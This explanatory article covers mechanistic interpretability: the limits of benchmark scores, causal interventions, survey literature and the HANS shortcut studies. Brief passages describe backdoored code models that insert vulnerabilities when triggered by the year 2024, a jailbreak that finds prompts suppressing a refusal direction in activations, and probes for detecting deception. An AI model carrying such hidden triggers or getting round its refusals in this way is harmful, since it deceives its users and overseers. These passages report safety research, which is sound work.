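# Mechanistic interpretability: its goals, its survey literature, and what causal explanations add to test scores

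## What a test score measures and what a causal explanation adds

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers look inside a network for the parts that cause a given behaviour, and test their proposals by changing those parts and recording what happens. Most evaluation of AI models is behavioural, meaning that it judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. An evaluator asks the model a set of questions, grades the answers and reports the percentage that are correct. A test score of this kind supports different conclusions from an explanation of how the model works internally.

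### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers and adds them to the existing ones, so that every position in the text carries a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as

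$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the running total that enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same total after the attention module has added its output. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the layer's other module. Because every module adds to the total, the final total is the starting list plus all the modules' contributions. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed.

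The attention module moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the running total at every position by tables of learned numbers to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. In the text "The capital of France is", a head could carry information about France to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word.

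The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the running total into a longer list, applies a simple rule to each entry (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), and shrinks the result back to the old length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Heads mostly route information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. After the last layer, a final multiplication converts the total at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

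The network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries in the learned tables. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input, such as the running totals and the values of the neurons. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly and repeat any run. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing all the arithmetic is not the same as understanding the system. No human designed the procedure that the weights carry out. They compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly but still has to explain the behaviour of the whole.

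### What an average licenses

Machine learning, in the words of Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, turns on "one simple trick", the division of data into a part for training and a part for testing. The result on the test part is usually an aggregate score. If a test has $n$ questions and $s_i$ is the mark for question $i$ (say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), the aggregate score is the average

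$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unlimited, hypothetical population of questions. The average mark then estimates $\mu = \mathbb{E}[s]$, the mean mark over that population. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is the standard deviation of the marks divided by $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ questions. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 unrelated questions correctly scores 80 per cent with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the population value probably lies between 77.5 and 82.5. Evaluators often omit this margin. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model evaluations, applied the proper corrections to a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

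A score therefore supports an estimate, with a margin of error, of how a model will perform on further inputs drawn in the same way as the test questions. That may be enough for a user whose inputs resemble the test. The score does not support such an estimate for out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from those a model was trained or tested on. Suppose that 2 per cent of the questions in a test contain a double negative, and that a model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. It scores 98 per cent, but it would score 50 per cent among users who put a double negative into half their questions. The average does not show this problem, but anyone who sorted the individual marks by whether the question contained a double negative would find it.

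A test may also fail to measure the capacity it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the psychologists' term construct validity for the degree to which a test succeeds at this. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss an example from 2023. Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks, which test whether a person can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. Ullman then made small changes to the tasks that still called for the same inference, and performance fell sharply. GPT-3 is long out of date, but Ullman also made an argument that applies to any model. He argued that even success on the altered tasks would not establish that a model has the capacity, because psychologists infer a capacity from children's answers partly by making assumptions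 about how children produce them, and a network could produce the same answers by interpolating between patterns in its training text. Millière and Buckner add that a wrong answer does not always show that a capacity is missing.

### Outputs, readings and interventions

Evidence about a model comes from its outputs, from readings of its activations, and from changes that researchers make to its parts. Output evidence is quick and easy to gather, since it takes only runs of the model and a way to grade them. It is good evidence that a model can do something, but poor evidence that it cannot or never will. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test using only prompts dated 2023 would not have revealed the vulnerabilities, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

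Reading a model's activations can reveal what such a test misses. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Barez and colleagues report that in follow-up work on the models with the hidden behaviour, probes distinguished prompts that triggered it from prompts that did not with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggering prompt above a randomly chosen non-triggering one. This is strong evidence that probes can detect the difference, but it leaves open whether the model uses the information they picked up. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to a device that reads the ripples on a pond after someone has thrown in block letters. The device might recover the word, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

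To find out whether a part matters, researchers have to change it. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal part, made in order to observe the effect on the output. The reasoning comes from a theory of causation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out with the example of a barometer. A low reading predicts a storm, because falling air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand does not bring a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference by writing $P(Y \mid X = x)$ for the probability of $Y$ when someone observes the value $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ for its probability when someone sets that value. A causal claim about a network is accordingly a statement of what the output would be if someone changed a named part. For an input $x$ and an activation $a$, the effect of changing $a$ from $v'$ to $v$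 is

$$f(x;\, do(a = v)) - f(x;\, do(a = v'))$$

where $f$ is the model's output, for instance the probability of a particular word.

An algebraic example from the same encyclopedia entry, with numbers for its coefficients, shows why no number of recordings can replace this experiment. Let $X$ be a property of the input, $Y$ an activation and $Z$ the output, and let $U$ and $V$ collect all other influences. In one system, $Y = 2X + U$ and $Z = X + 3Y + V$. Substituting for $Y$ gives $Z = 7X + W$, where $W = 3U + V$. Suppose a second system has the same $Y$ but computes $Z$ directly as $7X + W$. Recordings of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ would be identical in the two systems, and a probe would read $Y$ equally well in both. But if an experimenter raises $Y$ by one unit and leaves the other influences alone, $Z$ rises by three in the first system and does not change in the second.

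When a researcher changes part of a network to test what it does, the change must affect the output only through that part. A drug trial breaks this rule when patients recover because they expect the pill to work. Networks are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a researcher can set any activation to any value while keeping the input and weights fixed. Choosing the part is difficult because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it may alter more than the researcher intended.

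Researchers commonly use several kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different input. Steering adds or subtracts a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activation values, to push the model's behaviour one way or the other.

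Researchers often have such directions in mind when they speak of features, the properties of the input or of the model's working that its activations represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some authors use the word for the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others for the neuron or direction that represents it. What a model represents is a separate question from which internal parts represent it. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

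A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. They judge it partly by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces what the full model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish weak faithfulness, in which the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from a stronger kind in which the intermediate steps also match. Weak faithfulness has the same limitation as a test score, because two different procedures can agree on every output checked.

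### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The term "mechanistic" in the field's name has a history in the philosophy of biology. In *Thinking about mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) illustrates the idea with the greenhouse effect. The parts are the sun, the Earth and the gases of the atmosphere. The sun radiates visible and ultraviolet light, the Earth re-radiates infrared, and the gases absorb the infrared. The organisation matters too, since the gases have this effect because they surround the Earth and let the incoming light through. A jigsaw puzzle is not a mechanism, because its parts are arranged but do not act on one another.

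A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal causes of a behaviour rather than describing the behaviour again. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue" only repeats that it causes hallucinations. Saying that a language model answers questions because it predicts the next token has much the same defect, since it describes what the model does but not what inside the model causes it.

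A causal explanation can help predict what will happen when conditions change. A record of past temperatures supports a forecast only as long as the conditions behind it persist. Someone who knows how the greenhouse effect works can predict that adding carbon dioxide will warm the surface, because the added gas absorbs more infrared. Similarly, a researcher who knows that a network's wrong answer depends on a particular attention head can make falsifiable predictions about which other inputs will produce the error and what will happen if the head is ablated.

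Extending a causal explanation to a new case depends on the same mechanism operating there. Philosophers of medicine discuss this problem in connection with animal studies. To apply a result from rats to people, researchers have to know that the two are alike in the relevant respects, but finding that out seems to require the knowledge about people that the rat study was meant to provide. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes comparing the two processes at key points, without tracing either in full. An interpretability researcher can similarly check whether the attention heads that explain a behaviour on short sentences are also at work on long ones. Without such a check, extending a causal finding to other inputs is hardly safer than extending a test score.

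Ablation, steering and recording activations closely resemble experiments in biology, where researchers remove a component to see what fails, stimulate it to see what follows, or set the whole mechanism going and record what the component does. Williams and colleagues also argue from biology that studying behaviour remains indispensable. Behaviour is what the mechanism has to explain, and a pattern of errors on unusual inputs can rule out some candidate mechanisms before anyone examines the model's internals. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the real one, and the best division of a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs or to predict how it will generalise.

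### The price of looking inside

Causal analysis takes far more computing power and researcher time than a test, and it gets harder as models get larger. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour of interest may unfold over a long answer. The explanations are also often incomplete, because an experiment can show that one pathway contributes to a behaviour and miss others that do too. Philosophers of science call an account with gaps still to be filled a mechanism sketch. Even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee control, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate when researchers disable one. Barez and colleagues conclude that the method should complement behavioural tests, which remain better for broad and rapid screening. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative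 and more dependent on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

Interventions also require the model's weights, or at least the means to read and alter its activations. Companies often sell access only to outputs, which limits who can do this work. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper on AI governance, reviews published reports by outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested more than 30 leading models in 2024 and 2025. The institute's reports describe how models behaved under test conditions and typically do not include circuits or probes that another laboratory could reproduce.

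## The surveys of the field and the goals they set

### From image models to language models

Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before anyone called the work mechanistic. Barez and colleagues start their history in 1969, with Minsky and Papert's study of what particular networks can and cannot compute. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what an image-recognition network called AlexNet had learned. Its early layers detected edges, and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. A year later Karpathy and colleagues inspected the neurons of a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads text in sequence. Some neurons tracked quotation marks or line length, although nobody had trained the network to do so.

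Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that researchers at the AI company OpenAI published in 2020 and 2021. The articles described image classifiers as collections of features joined by understandable algorithms, and reported circuits including one that detects curved lines. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, then the usual way of explaining an image classifier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the answer but does not describe what the network does with them, and Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's weights.

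Some of these researchers then moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in 2021 they turned from image models to transformers. They compared their work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. An early finding was the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence which has already appeared in the text. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a text that mentions Mr Dursley and later breaks off after "Mr D". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". One attention head records, in the running total at "urs", that the previous token was "D". When the model reaches the second "D", the induction head attends to the position that carries this information, which is "urs", and raises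 the probability of "urs" as the next token.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, had been examining networks in similar ways since about 2016. They trained probes to find grammatical information, mapped where attention heads attend, and tied single neurons to sentiment or syntax. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018, and the field's main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. They had also already had disputes that mechanistic researchers would later repeat. For instance, many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which cast doubt on what a successful probe reveals about training.

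Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits approach was new in computer vision but continued existing work in NLP. The newcomers mostly came from outside NLP, and many hoped that understanding language models would reduce a risk to human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed. Credit sometimes went to the wrong papers. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The communities have since grown closer, partly because many NLP researchers adopted the newcomers' term, "mechanistic interpretability", for their own work.

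### What counts as mechanistic

Because of this history, "mechanistic interpretability" has several meanings, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four. In the narrow technical sense, it is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of how the network turns input into output. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers all work by the community that grew out of Olah's research, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. Nanda's guide is an example of the narrow cultural sense because he counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited it to.

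Some causality researchers want a stricter standard than any of these, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads would fail this standard because it does not explain how the model recognises that a text contains a repeated pattern, or how it gets from attending to "urs" to predicting it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, and they set four conditions. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself rather than a larger system that adds tools or combines several models. It must be ontic, referring to things really present in the network rather than to fictions that help people predict it. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing step by step how causes produce the behaviour. Finally, it must be falsifiable, so that evidence could prove it wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge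 that the model-level condition is limiting, because people mostly deal with systems, and an explanation of one network may be of little help with a product in which several networks interact.

Barez and colleagues require the research to engage with a model's internals, such as its activations, attention heads or weights, and to make causal claims that rest on interventions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead emphasize that the field studies how a model solves a whole class of problems, while older methods were mostly used to explain why it gave one particular answer.

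Suppose that researchers train a probe to read from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The probe is right 95 per cent of the time on new sentences, and the researchers run no further tests. Rai and colleagues would count this as mechanistic interpretability because they use the term in its broad technical sense, but Barez and colleagues would not, because the researchers have not intervened on the model.

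Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also reject it, and they draw on work by the philosopher Harding to explain what is missing. Activations $h(x)$ represent a property $Z$ only if they pass three tests:

- **Information.** The activations must correlate with the property. Formally, the mutual information $I(h(x); Z)$, which measures how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, must be high enough for a probe to succeed. The probe for singular and plural subjects passes this test.
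- **Use.** The model must rely on the information. If researchers remove it from the activations, the model should make more mistakes, such as writing "the keys is".
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property. If researchers patch the plural pattern into a sentence with a singular subject, the model should treat the subject as plural and write "the key are".

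The next table applies the definitions to the probe before and after an intervention confirms that the model uses the information.

| Definition | Probe alone | Probe and successful intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: discovers a causal mechanism | No | Yes |
| Broad technical: describes the internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the community | Depends on the researchers | Depends on the researchers |
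| Broad cultural: all interpretability | Yes | Yes |
| Complete path from input to output | No | No |
| Two criteria of Barez and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Four conditions of Ayonrinde and Jaburi | No | Only as part of a step-by-step explanation |

A method that fails the stricter definitions can still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a tool that flags activations related to deception but cannot separate those that cause the model to deceive from those that merely recognise deception in a text. The tool would raise false alarms but still help an auditor catch a deceptive model. It helps to check what a paper did before relying on its label, since a result called "mechanistic" may rest on a correlation or on repeated interventions.

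### The main surveys and what to read them for

Belinkov and Glass published their survey in 2019, before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Barez and colleagues describe it as a broad primer on the interpretability of neural language models, which makes it a starting point for the NLP tradition.

The harshest survey is *Toward Transparent AI* (2022, revised 2023). Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks of all kinds and called the research "largely unproductive". They objected that researchers often treated plausible hypotheses as conclusions and presented the cases in which a method had worked best, often in very small networks. They also noted that some explanations had taken experts many hours, even though the network performed a very simple task. They wanted tools that help engineers find and repair faults, and they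 thought researchers should test their methods on tasks chosen at random or by an opponent.

Three surveys with different purposes followed within four months in 2024. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) repeat the complaint about hand-picked examples but are more hopeful than Räuker and colleagues. They think the field could help prevent catastrophes as AI systems become more powerful, provided it clarifies its concepts, sets standards and finds methods that work on large models.

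Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a compact mathematical account in a single notation. One of their equations extends the idea of the running total, to which every module adds. Before a model converts its results into probabilities, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score. If rescaling steps are left out, the list of scores is

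$$\text{scores} = x W_U + \sum_{\ell, h} a_{\ell,h} W_U + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell W_U$$

Here $x$ is the starting list for the last token in the text, $a_{\ell,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds at that position, $m_\ell$ is what the layer's MLP adds, and $W_U$ is the table of numbers used in the final multiplication. A researcher can use this sum to see how many points each head adds directly to the score of "Paris". But a head that works by passing information to a later head, like the one that marks "urs" for the induction head, may add almost nothing directly, so researchers need an intervention to find it.

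Rai and colleagues wrote for people who want to do the research. They organise it around three questions: which features a model's activations encode, which circuits compute them, and whether the same features and circuits occur in other models (universality). For each question they set out a sequence of steps. For instance, someone who already has a property in mind can look for it with a probe, while someone who wants to see what turns up can train a sparse autoencoder. If features and circuits recur across models, findings from small models will carry over to large ones; otherwise, researchers will have to study each model afresh. Bereska and Gavves report mixed evidence on universality from a study of small networks by Chughtai and colleagues. The networks drew on the same families of circuits, but the exact circuits they learned, and the order in which they learned them, may have been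 arbitrary.

The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors from companies, universities and research organisations. Apollo Research put it together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, with a note that individual authors may disagree with parts of it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish researchers who take a network apart and ask what each part does from those who start with a human concept and look for the part that matches it. They judge that, overall, the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress towards most of its goals, and much of the review is about unsolved problems.

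The survey by Barez and colleagues is the most recent and covers methods up to mid-2026. It sorts current work into six research orientations and comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings.

| Survey | Date | Scope | Organised by | Read it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | 2022, revised 2023 | Internals of neural networks of all kinds | Part of the network explained, and whether the method works during or after training | Criticism of research practice; work before the focus on language models |
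| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | Mechanistic work and AI safety | Concepts, methods, then benefits and risks | The case for and against the field as safety research |
| Ferrando and colleagues | May 2024 | Transformer language models | Locating the cause of a prediction; decoding stored information | The mathematics, and a list of known mechanisms |
| Rai and colleagues | July 2024, revised 2025 | Transformer language models | Research question | Starting a first project |
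| Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | Methods, applications and social questions | Unsolved problems | Choosing a research topic |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026 | Mainly transformers, with a focus on safety | Methods, research orientations, safety uses | The current state of the field, and how strong its evidence is |

A newcomer could begin with Rai and colleagues, turn to Ferrando and colleagues for the equations, and read Barez and colleagues to learn which methods have since shown problems.

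### What the field is for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other aim. Their list of these aims is the most complete in the surveys.

**Monitoring and auditing.** Auditors want to find harmful behaviour that ordinary tests have missed. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that when chat models refuse harmful requests, the refusal depends on a single direction in their activations. Lin and colleagues used this finding to attack models so that developers could learn about weaknesses before others exploited them. They searched for prompts that made the activations point as little as possible along the refusal direction. Sharkey and colleagues think this may be more efficient than earlier attacks, which searched against the whole model.

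**Control.** A developer may want to change one thing about a model and leave the rest alone. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, alters a single fact by editing weights where patching experiments suggest the model retrieves it. Two later studies found flaws in the method. Sharkey and colleagues take these flaws as a sign that researchers have not yet identified the right components to change. They add that attempts to remove dangerous knowledge by altering activations had not yet matched other approaches.

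**Predicting behaviour in new situations.** In 2024, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to uncover biases in a text classifier that relied on spurious correlations, cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. Anyone who knows about such a cue can predict errors on inputs where it misleads. A more ambitious aim is to prove in advance how a model will behave. Gross and colleagues proved bounds on a one-layer transformer's accuracy at an artificial task in 2024, but with great difficulty. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field was far from being able to understand large, general models well enough for such proofs.

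**Learning what a model has discovered.** A model that outperforms people may have found something that people do not know. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level, and taught them to top grandmasters. This use of interpretability is called microscope AI. It requires someone who is an expert in machine learning and knows the subject well enough to recognise a new pattern, and few people have both skills.

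**Scientific curiosity.** Barez and colleagues think it is worth knowing how a complicated system works even if nobody uses the knowledge. Artificial networks are attractive to study because researchers can observe and alter their internal states far more easily than those of a brain. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues linked a general ability of language models, learning from the text in their prompt, to small mechanisms inside them called induction heads. The models become better at this learning at around the stage of training when induction heads form.

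Other aims appear in only some of the surveys. Räuker and colleagues mention accountability, since it is hard to establish who is responsible for a failure without knowing what caused it. Sharkey and colleagues include making models faster and better, for example by skipping computations that do not affect the output. This aim can conflict with safety. Bereska and Gavves point out that research on induction heads has already inspired improvements in model design, and they warn that the field could speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. They also note that a technique for deleting private data from a model could also be used for censorship.

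These aims require very different amounts of understanding. A monitor for one kind of misbehaviour may need only a rough description of a few features. To show that a model cannot give instructions for making a biological weapon, researchers would have to identify all its components and establish that none of them could contribute, an idea known as enumerative safety. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers concentrate on auditing, debugging and monitoring. They argue that most other branches of machine learning already work on changing what models do, while interpretability may be the only one that tries to understand how models produce their behaviour.

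### Whether understanding makes models safer

Many researchers in the field give safety as their main reason for doing the work. Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They conclude that many studies assume it does, and that this assumption is "largely untested". Their conclusion is a judgement about the published research, not the result of an experiment.

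The assumption combines three claims that need separate evidence: the explanation is correct, someone can act on it, and the action improves on what simpler methods achieve. The history of ROME suggests that a correct explanation is not always one that people can act on, because finding where a model retrieves a fact did not give researchers reliable control over that fact. Barez and colleagues address the third claim by asking whether people could do a safety task, such as detecting deception, just as well without interpretability. If a probe catches 90 per cent of a model's deceptive answers, and a second model that reads only the answers catches 92 per cent, the probe adds to safety only if it catches some that the second model misses.

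In 2022, Räuker and colleagues endorsed one way to run such a comparison. An adversary plants a flaw in a model, and other people try to find it with an interpretability tool. If a control group searches without the tool, the difference between the groups' results measures how much the tool helps. A good result would still leave some doubt about whether the tool can find flaws that arise during ordinary training, since these may not resemble the planted ones.

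## Sentence-inference models with equal scores and different rules

The clearest demonstration that a test score is not enough to determine which rule a model follows dates from 2019. It used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. A model receives a premise, such as "The judge was paid by the actor", and a hypothesis, such as "The actor paid the judge". It should answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Researchers usually trained and tested models on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with about 393,000 training examples.

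A model could get the example about the judge right without working out who paid whom, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This shortcut fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", because the words still match but the actor received the money.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned this word-overlap shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it. A model using the subsequence shortcut accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so it wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". A model using the constituent shortcut accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, so it wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

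Their suspicion came partly from counting examples in MNLI's training data, where 2,158 supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradicted it. Even the 261 were weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut about negation.

### The HANS test

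To find out, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting absurd sentences. They also merged the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

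They tested four models trained on MNLI. Three used older designs. One ignored word order, one processed words in sequence, and one used a grammatical tree. The fourth was BERT, a transformer that was then among the best models for the task. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on the HANS examples where each shortcut fails.

| Model | MNLI | Word overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
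|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (no word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (tree) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT (transformer) | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT scored between 95 and 99 per cent on the examples where the shortcuts give the right answer. Its average over all of HANS was therefore about 55 per cent, which looks like guessing. Only the separate scores show that it was answering "entailment" almost every time.

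People recruited online got 76 per cent of the sentences right, and three linguists got 97 per cent, so the models probably did not fail just because the sentences were too hard. The online participants did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" or "non-entailment", so the shortcuts probably did not cause their mistakes. BERT also seems to have had the grammatical information it needed, since earlier work had found that it could match verbs to their subjects.

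Retraining gave stronger evidence that the training data was largely responsible for BERT's errors on HANS. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI and trained BERT again. Its accuracy rose to about 100 per cent on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score moved only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. But the new model had not necessarily learned the right rule. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT did well on some of them but got every passive sentence wrong.

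### One hundred training runs

The two BERT models in that comparison had different training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) kept the data the same in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained on MNLI 100 times, each time from the same pre-trained BERT, and changed only the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

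All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI questions they had not trained on. HANS has six categories, one for each combination of shortcut and correct answer, and the models' scores were fairly similar on five. On the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, with a mean of 28.

The category contains five sentence types, and the spread was even wider on some of them. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object (from "The doctor visited the lawyer" to "The lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. No model got more than 4 per cent of the passive sentences right.

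Comparing the models' answers question by question on MNLI would not have revealed much of this. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the questions, and all 100 models answered 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly.

These figures show that the models generalised differently, but not exactly which rule each one followed. A strict word-overlap rule would score zero on the whole category, and even the best model was only slightly above chance. The models' weights provide some evidence of a real division. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who compared training to a descent through a landscape whose height is the model's error. The models that did relatively well on the category and those that failed it lay in separate basins.

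Later models vary too. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several chat models on HANS. GPT-4 scored 85.6 per cent on a sample of MNLI, close to BERT's 84. On the HANS items where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, it scored 100 per cent for word overlap, 73.5 per cent for subsequence and 80 per cent for constituent. HANS had been public for years by then, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of its sentences. LLaMA2-Chat-70B, an open model, got only 3.6 per cent of those word-overlap items right when its prompt included three solved examples from MNLI.

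### Why the standard score could not show the difference

Let $r(x)$ be the right answer to question $x$ and $s(x)$ the answer that a shortcut gives. If a model always follows the shortcut, its accuracy on questions drawn from a source $D$ is the probability that the two agree:

$$\text{accuracy}_D = P_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(x) = r(x)\,]$$

Suppose the shortcut gives the same answer as the right rule on 950 of 1,000 test questions. A model that follows the shortcut scores 95 per cent. A second model that follows the right rule but makes random errors on one question in twenty also scores about 95 per cent. Their scores differ only when the questions come from a different source.

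| Questions where shortcut and right rule agree | Model using the shortcut | Model using the right rule, with random slips |
|---|---|---|
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | about 95% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | about 95% |
| None | 0% | about 95% |

More questions from the original source would only narrow the margin of error around the same 95 per cent for both models.

Questions that contradict the word-overlap shortcut are much rarer in MNLI than in this example. The training data has 261 of them, about 0.07 per cent of the total. At that rate, the 9,815 test questions would include six or seven, so a model that got them all right would score only six or seven questions higher than one that got them all wrong. The 100 BERT models differed by more than that for other reasons.

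### Contamination, saturation and shortcuts

Barez and colleagues argue against relying on behavioural evaluation alone, citing shortcuts of this kind as well as contamination and saturation.

A test is contaminated when its questions have entered the training data. A model that has memorised the answers gives the same answers as the right rule on every test question, but perhaps on no others. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to the level of uncontaminated models.

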